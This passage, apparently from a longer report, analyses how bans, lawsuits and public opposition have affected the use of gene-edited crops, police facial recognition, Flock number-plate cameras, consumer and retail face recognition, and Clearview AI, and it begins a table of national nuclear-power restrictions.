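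After both withdrawals, other companies pursued modified versions of the same crops. In 2015 the American company Simplot began selling a different modified potato, one that bruises less easily. In 2024 the US Department of Agriculture cleared a drought-tolerant wheat from the Argentine company Bioceres for planting, 20 years after Monsanto gave up on its own modified wheat.

### Europe's new rules

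The EU loosened its rules for some plants on 17 June 2026, when it adopted a regulation on "new genomic techniques". The regulation covers targeted mutagenesis, which alters a plant's existing DNA at a chosen point, and cisgenesis, which adds a gene from a plant it could breed with. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, these plants remain under the old law. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the old law also covers new methods of mutagenesis.

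The regulation divides the plants into two categories. Those with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary plants once officials have verified them. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. At the European Parliament's request, plants designed to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides can't qualify for the first category, however small the genetic change.

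Those are the two traits behind most of the modified crops now growing in the Americas. Transgenic plants also stay under the existing law. Nearly 28 years after the moratorium began, the EU has made room for a newer technology without reopening its market to the crops that people protested against in the 1990s. Opponents still contest the details. In September 2026, *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* argued that the regulation's criteria for the easier category were not adequate by themselves.

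Field trials have started to recover a little, mainly through gene editing. Testbiotech counted about 100 trials of plants made with the new techniques in Europe, including the United Kingdom, between 2016 and March 2026. This averages about ten trials a year, compared with 254 notifications in the EU in 1998. Maize and potatoes were the most common plants in the recent trials.

Part of that recovery took place in Britain. The United Kingdom left the EU in 2020, and England has since removed the formal approval process for trials of many gene-edited plants. If researchers now run trials in England instead of France for that reason, some of the British trials are displaced EU activity and could return after July 2028. A combined European total can't show whether that has happened. Finding out would require trial counts for each country before and after each rule change, and some information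 about where the same companies had planned to work.

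## Checking bans against actual use in police facial recognition

Police facial recognition is the AI market with the longest record of organised opposition, and American cities have been banning it since 2019. The bans are easier to count than the searches they were supposed to stop, because a police search for a face takes seconds, can run on another agency's computer and may never appear in a court file. Europe's halt on genetically modified crops was easier to check, because researchers could look at what farmers had planted.

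To identify a suspect with facial recognition, police usually compare a picture, such as a frame from a shop's security camera, with mugshots or driving-licence photographs. The software ranks the closest candidates, and an officer is supposed to look for other evidence before arresting anyone. Live facial recognition instead compares everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people.

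Campaigners had good evidence for their complaint about unequal error rates. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, found that many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. In January 2020 a false match led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed. Better software would reduce these errors but would also make it easier to track people who have done nothing wrong, which many campaigners oppose however accurate the matching is.

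### American bans and their reversals

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police from using facial recognition. Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) who helped draft the law, pointed to China's use of the technology to track and control people. Few people in the city opposed the ban, according to Fortune (2019).

About 18 cities had facial recognition bans by the end of 2020 and five more passed them in 2021, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. The article counted no new bans in 2022 or 2023, but it missed at least one. In 2023 the Anchorage Assembly in Alaska voted 10–1 to stop city agencies from using, buying or accessing the technology, according to an earlier Biometric Update article, *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*. The later article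 may have left Anchorage out because the city's law has exceptions, including one for investigations that involve several agencies. But other cities' bans have exceptions too, so Anchorage should count.

Other totals also differ. VICE called Minneapolis the 16th city to pass a ban when it voted in February 2021. In spring 2022, Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* counted 17 full or partial bans in cities and counties. Biometric Update reported that the Security Industry Association, a trade body, later counted 21 cities or counties plus the state of Vermont. These counts probably define a ban differently, but they all suggest that bans spread much more slowly after 2021. Even the highest count covers a tiny share of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, although that share includes the police in some large cities.

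Most states that acted chose milder rules. Washington and Colorado, for example, required agencies to report on their use of facial recognition and meet testing standards, according to Rutgers Policy Lab (2026).

Some places also reversed their bans. Virginia approved a ban on local police use in 2021 and ended it in July 2022. New Orleans passed its ban in December 2020 and overturned it, also in July 2022. Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, attributed the shift in attitudes to rising crime and more lobbying by the companies that make the software. Homicide reports in New Orleans had risen 67% over two years compared with the previous two. The two causes are hard to separate because they occurred at the same time. Homicides in New Orleans fell steeply after 2022, but the council did not restore the ban.

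Virginia replaced its 2021 ban with a law that prohibited live surveillance and did not allow a match alone to justify a warrant, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). Lashrecse Aird, the former state legislator behind the ban, said companies wanted to use the new law as a model for defeating bans elsewhere.

California's moratorium applied only to facial recognition in body cameras. It began in January 2020 and expired three years later, after a failed attempt in the state Senate to make it permanent, CPO Magazine reported. Phil Ting, a legislator who had co-sponsored the moratorium, then proposed a bill that would have let police use the technology under certain conditions.

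The moratorium probably stopped very little activity while it lasted. Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, had already decided in 2019 not to put face matching in them. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras with face matching. A count of American laws would not show that change, because the original decision came from the company.

### The companies that withdrew and Clearview AI

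Three large technology companies restricted their sales of facial recognition within four days of each other in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd. All three policies were still in place in 2025, but none was a complete withdrawal from the market.

IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition software. In 2023 it agreed to build a biometric system with face matching for the British Home Office, under a contract worth about £55 million. IBM said this was consistent with its pledge because the system was not a general-purpose product and would not be used for mass surveillance.

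Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face-matching service, Rekognition, and extended it indefinitely in 2021. The moratorium covers police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition, and Amazon said this did not break the moratorium.

Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until a national law governed it. In 2024 the company also banned those departments from using its OpenAI-based cloud service for facial recognition.

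The effect on the market was probably small. Amazon had only a few known police customers, and specialist companies such as NEC and Idemia already supplied many of the larger systems. None of the three companies published its police sales, so this is an inference. Cities were also passing bans when the announcements came, so even a clear fall in sales would have been hard to attribute to the companies' decisions.

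Clearview AI, a New York company, kept selling its facial recognition software. It had copied billions of photographs from websites and social media without asking the people in them, so police could use the software to identify someone who had never been arrested. The company said in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its software in the past year, and by 2021 it claimed 3,100. BuzzFeed News found in 2021 that staff at about 1,800 public bodies had used or tested the software before March 2020, many of them through free trials, so the increase in the company's counts doesn't show how much its sales grew.

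The number of searches is a closer measure of use. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in March 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches, although the BBC could not verify the figure. Police used the software for prominent cases as well as ordinary crime. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Miami's police department assigned two detectives to run photographs of rioters through Clearview's software, according to The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans*.

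In September 2025 Clearview also signed a $3.75 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. A 2022 settlement of a privacy lawsuit had already barred Clearview from selling its database to most private companies, which made government customers more important to it.

There is little evidence that Clearview grew because the larger companies had left. It was growing quickly before June 2020. Its product also differed from Amazon's, whose customers had to supply their own photographs to search. Clearview's main attraction was its collection of other people's photographs, so an agency could have wanted it even if Amazon had kept selling to police.

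### Searches in cities with bans

A ban on owning the software may not stop officers from using the results. EFF, a digital rights group, warned cities that they also needed to ban the use of information from searches run by others, but many did not. The Markup examined 17 bans and found six cities where officials said that police could still get information from facial recognition run by others. Pittsburgh's law exempted software shared by other police departments. "This does not stop facial recognition," said Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for the law under protest.

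A ban's wording may not make clear what police are allowed to do. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, told The Markup that officers could use facial recognition results from outside agencies and businesses. An ACLU lawyer disagreed, because the city's law barred it from spending any resources on facial recognition, including officers' time.

Police in San Francisco and Austin, Texas, repeatedly asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them despite local bans, according to a Washington Post investigation by MacMillan (2024). FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reported five requests from San Francisco since 2019 and at least 13 from Austin since 2020. Comparing these requests with the number of searches police would have made without a ban gives a rough estimate of leakage, meaning activity the ban displaced rather than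 stopped.

Two other cities provide possible baselines. Police in Long Beach, California, reportedly ran more than 4,000 searches between 2009 and 2020. New Orleans police ran 13 in the nine months from October 2022, after the city overturned its ban. The table shows all four figures adjusted for population and time.

| City | Recorded searches or requests | Per 100,000 people per year |
|---|---|---|
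| Long Beach, no ban | over 4,000 in 12 years | about 70 |
| New Orleans, after its ban | 13 in nine months | about 4.5 |
| Austin, during its ban | at least 13 in about four years | about 0.3 |
| San Francisco, during its ban | 5 in about five years | about 0.1 |

Dividing Austin's rate by New Orleans's gives leakage of about 0.07, and the same calculation for San Francisco gives about 0.02. Using Long Beach as the baseline makes both figures far smaller. By this measure, the bans appear to have stopped more than 90% of the searches these police forces would otherwise have made.

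The requests were counted, but the size of the reduction is inferred and may well be too large. Nobody knows whether San Francisco without a ban would have resembled New Orleans or Long Beach, and the two baselines differ by a factor of about 15. New Orleans limited searches mainly to violent crime, while the reported searches in Long Beach often had no criminal case number attached.

Some outside searches are also missing from the count. In 2020 San Francisco police circulated a photograph of a suspect in a shooting and asked other agencies to help identify him. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, replied with a name it had found through facial recognition. Its director told The Markup that it runs a face search whenever it receives an identification request. An officer who asks for help identifying someone can therefore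 set off a face search without requesting one. FindBiometrics reported that San Francisco's five requests produced no matches, so this case is probably not among them.

San Francisco officials objected, and the police department said it would not use such identifications in the future. Although the ban had not prevented the search, it gave officials grounds to challenge the police.

Private cameras create a larger gap in the records. In New Orleans, official search records omit most of the city's use of facial recognition. The 13 official searches led to no arrests and produced possible identities in five cases, two of which were bad matches. But in 2025 the Washington Post revealed that a private organisation, Project NOLA, was running live facial recognition on its own camera network and sending alerts to police officers' phones. These alerts had contributed to dozens of arrests. The police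 said they had paused the programme, but according to Stanley (2026), an analyst at the ACLU, it was still running in 2026 in violation of city law.

### Federal agencies

City bans do not bind federal agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. It reported in 2021 that 20 of them owned or used facial recognition. Fourteen used systems belonging to states, companies or other outside organisations, and 13 of those 14 did not know exactly which systems their staff were using.

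The GAO found in 2023 that agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments had run about 60,000 searches on outside services before requiring any training in how to use them. GAO's audits are better evidence than vendors' customer counts because the auditors asked for search records, but the audits cover only the searches that agencies had recorded.

In 2025 ICE officers began using facial recognition on the street with Mobile Fortify, a phone app that lets them photograph someone and compare the face with government databases. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that the app had been used for more than 100,000 scans. Biometric Update reported that NEC supplied the software and that officers increasingly used it on protesters as well as suspected immigration offenders.

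Most of these scans come from a new use that the federal government created for the technology, not from police work displaced by the city bans. San Francisco's police would not have been checking people's immigration status even if the city had allowed them to use facial recognition. The federal government could create this use because the opposition had won mainly in city councils.

### Britain and the European Union

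In Britain, years of opposition have not stopped police use of facial recognition from growing. Campaigners won a case in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The court objected to the force's policies and its checks for bias, not to the technology itself. South Wales Police revised its rules and resumed using the technology in 2022.

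Police in England and Wales scanned about 4.7 million faces with live cameras in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before, according to an investigation by the Guardian and Liberty Investigates. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. It scanned more than three million faces and recorded ten false alerts, eight of which involved Black people.

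The arrest figures do not show how many crimes the police would have left unsolved without the cameras. Some of the people arrested were already wanted, and officers might have found them by other means. The opposition may also have had an effect even though the number of scans rose. Scans could have risen even faster without the 2020 ruling, which kept one of the leading forces from using live cameras for well over a year.

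Parliament had still not passed a law specifically about police facial recognition when the government opened a consultation on one in December 2025. In January 2026, before the consultation had produced a result, ministers announced plans to increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition cameras from 10 to 50.

The EU's AI Act is more restrictive. Since February 2025, it has allowed police to use live facial recognition in public places only to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction; to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life; and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass a law permitting such use. A court or independent authority must also approve each operation, although police can begin an urgent one and apply within 24 hours. The Act also bans the mass copying of face images from the internet to build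 databases, which is Clearview's method.

These limits still allow much police use, including searches of recorded footage, which are subject to separate rules. Governments may also test the limits. In spring 2025, Hungary changed its law to let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events, including the Budapest Pride march. Critics argued that the change broke EU law.

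Comparing Britain with the EU can't show how much activity the AI Act prevented. British police were using live facial recognition far more than most European forces before the Act existed, so the two would probably have followed different paths anyway. In many EU countries the Act restricted a market that had barely begun. Any loss of activity from the Act's legal limits is therefore an inference.

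### Cities that dropped Flock Safety

Police cameras that read number plates are a more current test, with better customer figures. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, is the largest American supplier in the news. Its cameras record the plate, colour and model of every passing vehicle. Police can search their own records and any that other agencies across the country share with them.

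The national network became the main target of opposition. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police were running searches for ICE, and that a Texas officer had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion. *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff* (Cox, 2026) reports that this coverage led many cities to remove the cameras or change suppliers. People have also attacked the cameras with paint, cars and chainsaws in at least 36 states, according to *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026).

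The opposition crosses party lines. Tempe, Arizona, decided in August 2026 to take its cameras down, and the more conservative town of Cave Creek did the same three hours later (Fortune, 2026). Tempe's monthly audits had found no misuse and its mayor said the cameras had helped the police, but he judged the risk of misuse too great. In November, San Diego's council also voted to end its use of the cameras (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams*), though the mayor could veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*).

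Other places first tried to fix the problem. Flagstaff, Arizona, withdrew its data from Flock's national and statewide search networks in late 2025, according to Michigan Public (2026), but Gioino lists it among the cities that had dropped Flock by March 2026.

Opponents of the cameras keep the main tallies of lost customers. The figures below come from NPR's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*, TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) and The Atlanta Focal's *Flock Safety cuts 391 jobs* (2026).

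| Who counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| DeFlock, a campaign database | to August 2026 | about 100 cities, including some that rejected a deal |
| Secure Justice, a campaign group | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 cities and counties |
| Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the cameras | to early December 2026 | more than 280 police agencies |

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* lists 214 cases, 165 of them in 2026, including 90 in August. The count includes suspensions, some of which may be temporary. The tracker dates each case from the vote, announcement or news report, not from when the cameras stopped recording. The August jump therefore measures decisions, and the number of working cameras may not fall until later.

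If August's pace had continued, about 270 more places would have cancelled between September and the end of November, but the December total is only about 66 higher than the August one. This suggests that cancellations slowed after the summer, though the evidence isn't firm because the two totals come from different organisations with different definitions.

Flock had customers in more than 5,000 communities, so 280 losses are about 5.6% of the total. Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network* gives a company figure of more than 6,000 municipalities, which would lower the share to 4.7%. Flock was still signing new customers. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, told NPR in August that it would gain seven customers for every one that left in 2026, while a spokesperson told reporters the ratio was about ten to one. The company didn't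 publish the number of new customers used for either ratio.

Both ratios give every customer equal weight, so losing San Diego, with about 1.4 million people, counts the same as gaining a small town with a handful of cameras. Revenue would be a better measure. Flock told Fortune that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had passed $500 million in the first half of 2026. That averages about $100,000 per community, so 280 average customers would be worth about $28 million a year. The actual loss could be much larger if big cities left, or smaller if some of the 280 had only suspended their cameras.

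Most of the recorded cancellations also came after the first half of 2026. In December, Flock cut 391 of its 1,409 jobs after growing more slowly than expected that year, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026) reports that another 18% of staff had left voluntarily in October, when the company had about 1,600 employees. These figures don't quite fit together, but they imply that Flock lost between 36% and 41% of its workforce in about two months.

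The cancellations and job cuts have been measured, but it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that opposition pushed Flock's sales below their baseline. The company had probably hired for faster growth, and councils often cited privacy or data sharing when they left. But the founders blamed some of their difficulties on the whole industry, and some cities complained about cost. Nothing published so far shows that Flock's total revenue has fallen. Its drone business was growing fastest, so revenue from number-plate cameras could shrink while the company's total rises.

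Losing one city can also make Flock's cameras less useful elsewhere. A police force in a neighbouring county pays partly for access to other places' records, and each departure leaves it with fewer to search. If enough cities leave, some customers whose own residents never objected may decide the subscription isn't worth the price. Genetically modified wheat suffered the same kind of spreading loss, but there is no good measure of it yet for Flock.

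Some of the lost business has gone to competitors. Denver and Longmont, Colorado, signed with other suppliers, including Axon. Axon told investors that a significant number of agencies wanted to switch to its number-plate readers. It declined to tell NPR how much business it had gained, so the total amount that moved to competitors is unknown.

For opponents of all number-plate surveillance, changing suppliers achieves little. Axon also works with the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. The contract's length can matter more than the supplier. Denver signed with Axon for one year, so its residents can soon revisit the decision. Douglas County, also in Colorado, agreed to pay Axon nearly $23 million over ten years, according to Axios' *Flock CEO says DCSO will regret swap* (2026).

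## Following face recognition products that are withdrawn and return

A city council usually votes in public when the city drops its surveillance cameras, but a company that sells face recognition to consumers or shops can withdraw it without fully explaining why and bring it back years later in a different product. Most of the pressure on these companies has come from lawsuits, regulators and damage to their reputation. On the day a withdrawal is announced, observers can't tell whether the product will end for good, the same company will return to the technique for another purpose, or another company will take the market.

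### The right to sue in Illinois

Illinois passed its *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) two years before Facebook began identifying people in photos by their faces. Under the act, before a private company collects a fingerprint or a faceprint (a set of measurements that identifies a face), it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get written consent.

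This law lets the people affected sue, while many privacy laws leave enforcement to officials. Its section on lawsuits, the Illinois General Assembly's *Right of action*, sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are greater. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. A company that took faceprints from a million people without consent could owe $1 billion even if none had lost money.

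The largest settlements have been much smaller than the theoretical maximum:

| Company | What people sued over | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Faceprints from users' photos | $650 million (2021) |
| Google | Faceprints in Google Photos | $100 million (2022) |
| TikTok | Face data from videos, with other privacy claims | $92 million (2022) |
| BNSF, a railway | Truck drivers' fingerprints | $75 million (2024) |
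| Clearview AI | Faceprints from photos on the internet | A 23% stake, valued at about $52 million (2025) |

Facebook had roughly 7 million affected users in Illinois, so it paid less than a tenth of what it would have paid at $1,000 per user. The sum was less than Facebook earned in revenue every three days in 2020. Texas has a similar law that only the state's attorney general can enforce, and it has led to larger payments: $1.4 billion from Facebook's parent company, Meta, in 2024 and $1.375 billion from Google in 2025. Google's settlement also covered location tracking and private browsing.

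Some companies avoid the risk by keeping products or features out of Illinois. Sony didn't sell its robot dog Aibo there, because the dog recognises its owners' faces. In 2018 Google withheld a feature from the state that matched selfies with paintings. When Amazon added recognition of regular visitors to its Ring doorbells in December 2025, it excluded Illinois, Texas and the city of Portland, Oregon. These exclusions do reduce activity, but probably not by much, because Illinois has less than 4% of the American population and people there can still buy a Ring doorbell without that feature.

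Damages became much harder to predict in 2023, when the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan could count as a separate violation. The defendant, the burger chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to about 9,500 employees who had scanned their fingerprints at work. The legislature responded in August 2024 by amending the law to limit each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. An employee who scanned a finger twice a day for 250 working days could previously have claimed $500,000 for negligent violations, but can now claim at most $1,000.

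Several trial courts then held that the amendment didn't help companies already facing lawsuits, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). A federal appeals court reversed those rulings on 1 April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois’ Biometric Privacy Law Amendment Deemed Retroactive* (2026) put the possible savings for companies at millions or even billions of dollars. Illinois courts don't have to follow a federal court's reading of state law.

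The amendment helps an employer with a fingerprint clock far more than a company with a photo app. A million app users with one faceprint each could still claim $1 billion in total, so the company still has a reason to leave Illinois out. Amazon made its decision about Ring 16 months after the amendment.

### Facebook's photo tagging

Facebook introduced face recognition that suggested names for people in photos in the United States in December 2010 and switched it on by default. It turned the feature off in the European Union in 2012 after an audit by the Irish data protection regulator, then brought it back in 2018 for users who chose to switch it on. The EU's new data protection rules required explicit consent for face recognition data, which gave Facebook a clear way to offer the feature legally.

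In November 2021 Meta said it would shut down Facebook's face recognition system worldwide and delete more than a billion faceprints. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had switched the feature on, so low use doesn't explain the decision. Meta cited public concern and the absence of clear rules. The Illinois settlement had also received final approval nine months earlier, and the company was facing a scandal over internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. It's hard to say how much each of these factors contributed. Facebook didn't charge for name suggestions, so it lost no direct sales by dropping them.

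Meta kept the underlying software. In October 2024 it announced tests of face matching for two other purposes: spotting scam advertisements that use celebrities' faces, and letting people locked out of their accounts prove who they are with a video. It initially left out Illinois, Texas, Britain, the EU and South Korea, then extended the tests to Britain and the EU in March 2025.

Meta returned to face recognition for a different purpose and has not brought back the name suggestions. Fake celebrity advertisements had made the technique more useful to Meta, and the new design needed less data. Meta said it would delete the face data after each comparison, and the scam tests began with about 50,000 public figures. The 2021 withdrawal was still almost complete when measured by the number of stored faceprints, but Meta went just under three years without using face recognition on its users at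 all.

### Camera glasses

Google began selling Glass, a $1,500 frame with a camera and a small display, to selected testers in 2013. Some bars banned it because other customers didn't want a stranger filming them. Google refused to allow face recognition apps on it. The company ended consumer sales in January 2015 without publishing how many it had sold.

Besides raising privacy concerns, Glass was expensive, its battery ran down quickly, and most people had little use for it. From 2017, Google had more success selling it to factories and warehouses, where workers could read instructions with both hands free. The employer chose the device, and the people nearby were mostly colleagues who knew what it was. Google stopped selling the workplace version in 2023.

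By then Facebook had entered the consumer market with EssilorLuxottica, the owner of Ray-Ban. The two companies released camera glasses in September 2021, two months before Facebook gave up face recognition for photo tagging. The glasses cost $299 and looked like ordinary sunglasses. Later models added an assistant that can answer questions about what the wearer is looking at. EssilorLuxottica's *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reports sales of more than 7 million pairs in 2025.

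A lower price, a less conspicuous design and more everyday uses probably explain most of the difference. Public attention had also faded since 2015, but nothing suggests that people had come to like being filmed. Very few of those 7 million sales can be sales that Glass lost, since most of the buyers would never have paid $1,500 for it. If the hostility to Glass had a lasting effect, it delayed this kind of product, though technical shortcomings would have caused much of that delay anyway.

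Hostility to smart glasses returned as sales grew. *Meta's Smart Glasses PR Cleanup Campaign Is in Full Swing* (Pero, 2026) describes bans in public and private places, criticism from celebrities and politicians, and complaints about secret filming. In October 2026, Norway's government said it would seek a temporary ban on the glasses in certain public spaces (ABC News, *Privacy concerns put smart glasses under scrutiny as Norway seeks temporary ban*, 2026).

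Sales kept growing, but more slowly. EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026) cites an estimate by the research company Omdia that manufacturers shipped 4.2 million pairs of AI glasses in the first half of 2026, 127% more than a year earlier. Meta had 81.3% of the market. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) reports that the company's revenue from wearables, which include its hearing glasses, grew only 20% in the third quarter.

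The 127% figure may overstate how strong the earlier months were. It implies that companies shipped about 1.85 million pairs in the first half of 2025. If EssilorLuxottica counted the same way, more than 5 million of its 7 million sales that year came in the second half, and shipments then fell in early 2026. Christmas and new models could explain that fall, and the two counts may not be comparable.

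Norway's proposal can't have caused the slowdown in the third quarter, because the government announced it five days after the quarter ended. Earlier bans and bad publicity could have contributed. But some buyers may have been waiting for Meta's new models, which it announced in late September, or for Google's own AI glasses, due by the end of the year. Others may have chosen Meta's cheaper own-brand glasses.

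EssilorLuxottica's shares had nearly halved from their peak a year earlier, and analysts blamed concerns about privacy, expected sales of the glasses and how the company was run, according to KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. The shares rose more than 14% the day after the third-quarter results because ordinary eyewear had sold well.

In September 2026 Meta announced its first glasses without a camera, which start at $349. Pero sees the timing as a response to the backlash. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) reports that Meta began developing them well before the backlash, apparently to make the glasses lighter and cheaper. Both may be right, since the criticism could have affected when and how Meta sold a product it already had. If buyers choose these instead of camera glasses, the backlash will have changed which glasses people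 wear without reducing the number sold.

### The attempt to add face recognition to glasses

Meta's glasses can already supply video to another company's face recognition service. In 2024, two Harvard students sent video from Ray-Ban Metas to PimEyes, a website that searches the internet for matching faces, and identified strangers within minutes. Keeping face recognition out of the glasses therefore makes identifying people less convenient but doesn't prevent it.

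Reports appeared in 2025 that Meta was developing face recognition for its own glasses. In February 2026, the New York Times described internal documents about a feature called NameTag. One memo discussed releasing it in a "dynamic political environment", when privacy campaigners would be busy with other things. Three US senators demanded answers in March, according to EPIC's *Senators Demand Answers on Meta’s Plans for Facial Recognition ‘Smart’ Glasses* (2026). In April, more than 70 advocacy groups asked Meta to drop the feature.

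On 4 June, WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses* revealed that much of the software was already in the glasses' companion app, although Meta had never switched it on. The software would have compared faces with a database on the wearer's phone and shown an alert when it recognised someone. It would also have stored cropped images of people it didn't recognise. The app was on more than 50 million phones, according to a second WIRED article. A Meta executive replied that the feature "does not exist", but the company's next update, released a day after the first article, removed nearly all of the code.

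Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* that Meta denied the timing was related. But the removal came after five months and only one day after the publicity, so publicity is the most likely explanation. The removal doesn't show that Meta has abandoned the idea. Cox (2026) reports in *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* that in August the US patent office published a Meta patent for using face recognition to identify people and make video highlights of an evening. The patent is weak evidence about Meta's current plans, because companies usually file patents long before publication and never use many of them.

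NameTag had no customers, so removing it did not reduce existing sales. The only possible loss is in sales Meta might have made later with the feature, and nobody has a good baseline for estimating those.

### Face recognition in shops

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to look for people it suspected of theft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, found that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed customers, accused them in front of others and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Shops in mainly Black and Asian areas were more likely to get false matches.

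In December 2023 the FTC banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and any software built from them. The FTC did not fine the company. The order can't have caused Rite Aid to withdraw the system, because the company had stopped using it by 2020, when Reuters published an investigation. Rite Aid went bankrupt twice and closed its last shops in October 2025, before the ban was due to end.

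Other retailers were still using face recognition. The British supermarket Sainsbury's began a trial in two shops in September 2025. In January 2026 the supermarket chain Wegmans was displaying signs in New York City, required by city law, telling customers that it collected face data. These chains were dealing with theft in their own shops, so their use of face recognition did not replace Rite Aid's.

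A 2024 trial in 25 New Zealand supermarkets helps explain why retailers are interested. An evaluation for the company that ran it, Foodstuffs North Island, estimated that serious incidents such as assaults and threats fell by 16%. The system scanned faces about 226 million times, counting repeat visits, and produced 1,742 alerts. Staff confirmed 1,208 of these as matches, or about seven in ten. The country's privacy commissioner found that the trial complied with the law, partly because the system deleted almost all faces within a minute and staff had to check each alert.

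Legal setbacks for face recognition can be partly reversed, as happened with the Australian hardware chain Bunnings. It stopped using the technology in 2022 after a consumer group publicised the practice. The privacy regulator ruled in 2024 that Bunnings had broken the law, but in February 2026 a tribunal decided that the chain had been entitled to scan faces to deal with serious crime in its shops, though it had not informed customers properly. Retailers now have more legal guidance than Rite Aid had, and rising concern about theft and violence has made the systems more attractive to them. Most shops don't have to report their use of face recognition, so it isn't possible to say how much the market has grown.

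### Clearview AI outside the United States

Clearview has faced orders in at least eight countries over the photographs it copied from the internet. The main ones were:

| Place | Decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Found unlawful in February 2021; three provinces then ordered it to stop collecting and delete photographs | Clearview had already left in July 2020; a court upheld British Columbia's order in 2024 |
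| Australia | Ordered in November 2021 to stop collecting and delete photographs | Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023; the regulator stopped pursuing the case in 2024 |
| Italy, Greece and France | Fines of €20 million each in 2022 | France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied |
| United Kingdom | Fine of £7.5 million in 2022 | A tribunal overturned it in 2023; a higher one sided with the regulator in 2025 |
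| Netherlands | Fine of €30.5 million in 2024 | Clearview called the decision unenforceable |

The EU fines and the French penalty total €95.7 million, and there is no public sign that Clearview has paid any of it. The company has no offices or customers in the EU, so regulators there have little they can seize. The Dutch regulator said it was considering whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint, hoping to expose the managers to arrest if they travelled to Europe.

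The orders and investigations helped keep Clearview from selling in these places. Regulators could also punish local customers, as Sweden's did when it fined the police for using the software. The lost business was probably modest, because BuzzFeed News found that staff at only 88 public bodies and universities outside the United States had used Clearview by February 2020, many of them on free trials.

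Clearview kept collecting photographs, and its database grew from about 3 billion images in early 2020 to more than 50 billion by 2024. The company doesn't publish a count by country, but the database almost certainly includes many more Europeans, Canadians and Australians than before. The orders largely stopped local police from using Clearview, but they did very little for people who objected to being in the database.

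Clearview argued in Canada that it couldn't tell which photographs showed Canadians. But when it settled a lawsuit under the Illinois act in 2022, it agreed to let Illinois residents block their faces from its search results. An American court could enforce that agreement against an American company, but no foreign regulator has managed to enforce its own orders against Clearview.

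## Measuring how long the effect lasts

Meta went almost three years without using facial recognition on its users, but one company's withdrawal can't show how long such effects usually last. National restrictions on nuclear power are better for estimating a typical duration, because many countries have imposed them and several have since lifted them.

### A table of spells

A spell runs from the start of a restriction to its end, or to today if it is still in force. The table includes cases where a government, parliament or electorate stopped an existing or planned nuclear programme. It leaves out Spain and the Netherlands because they loosened their restrictions in stages, with no single end date.

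| Country | Start | Restriction | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 1990 | Parliament halted new construction | 1993: parliament lifted the halt | 3 |
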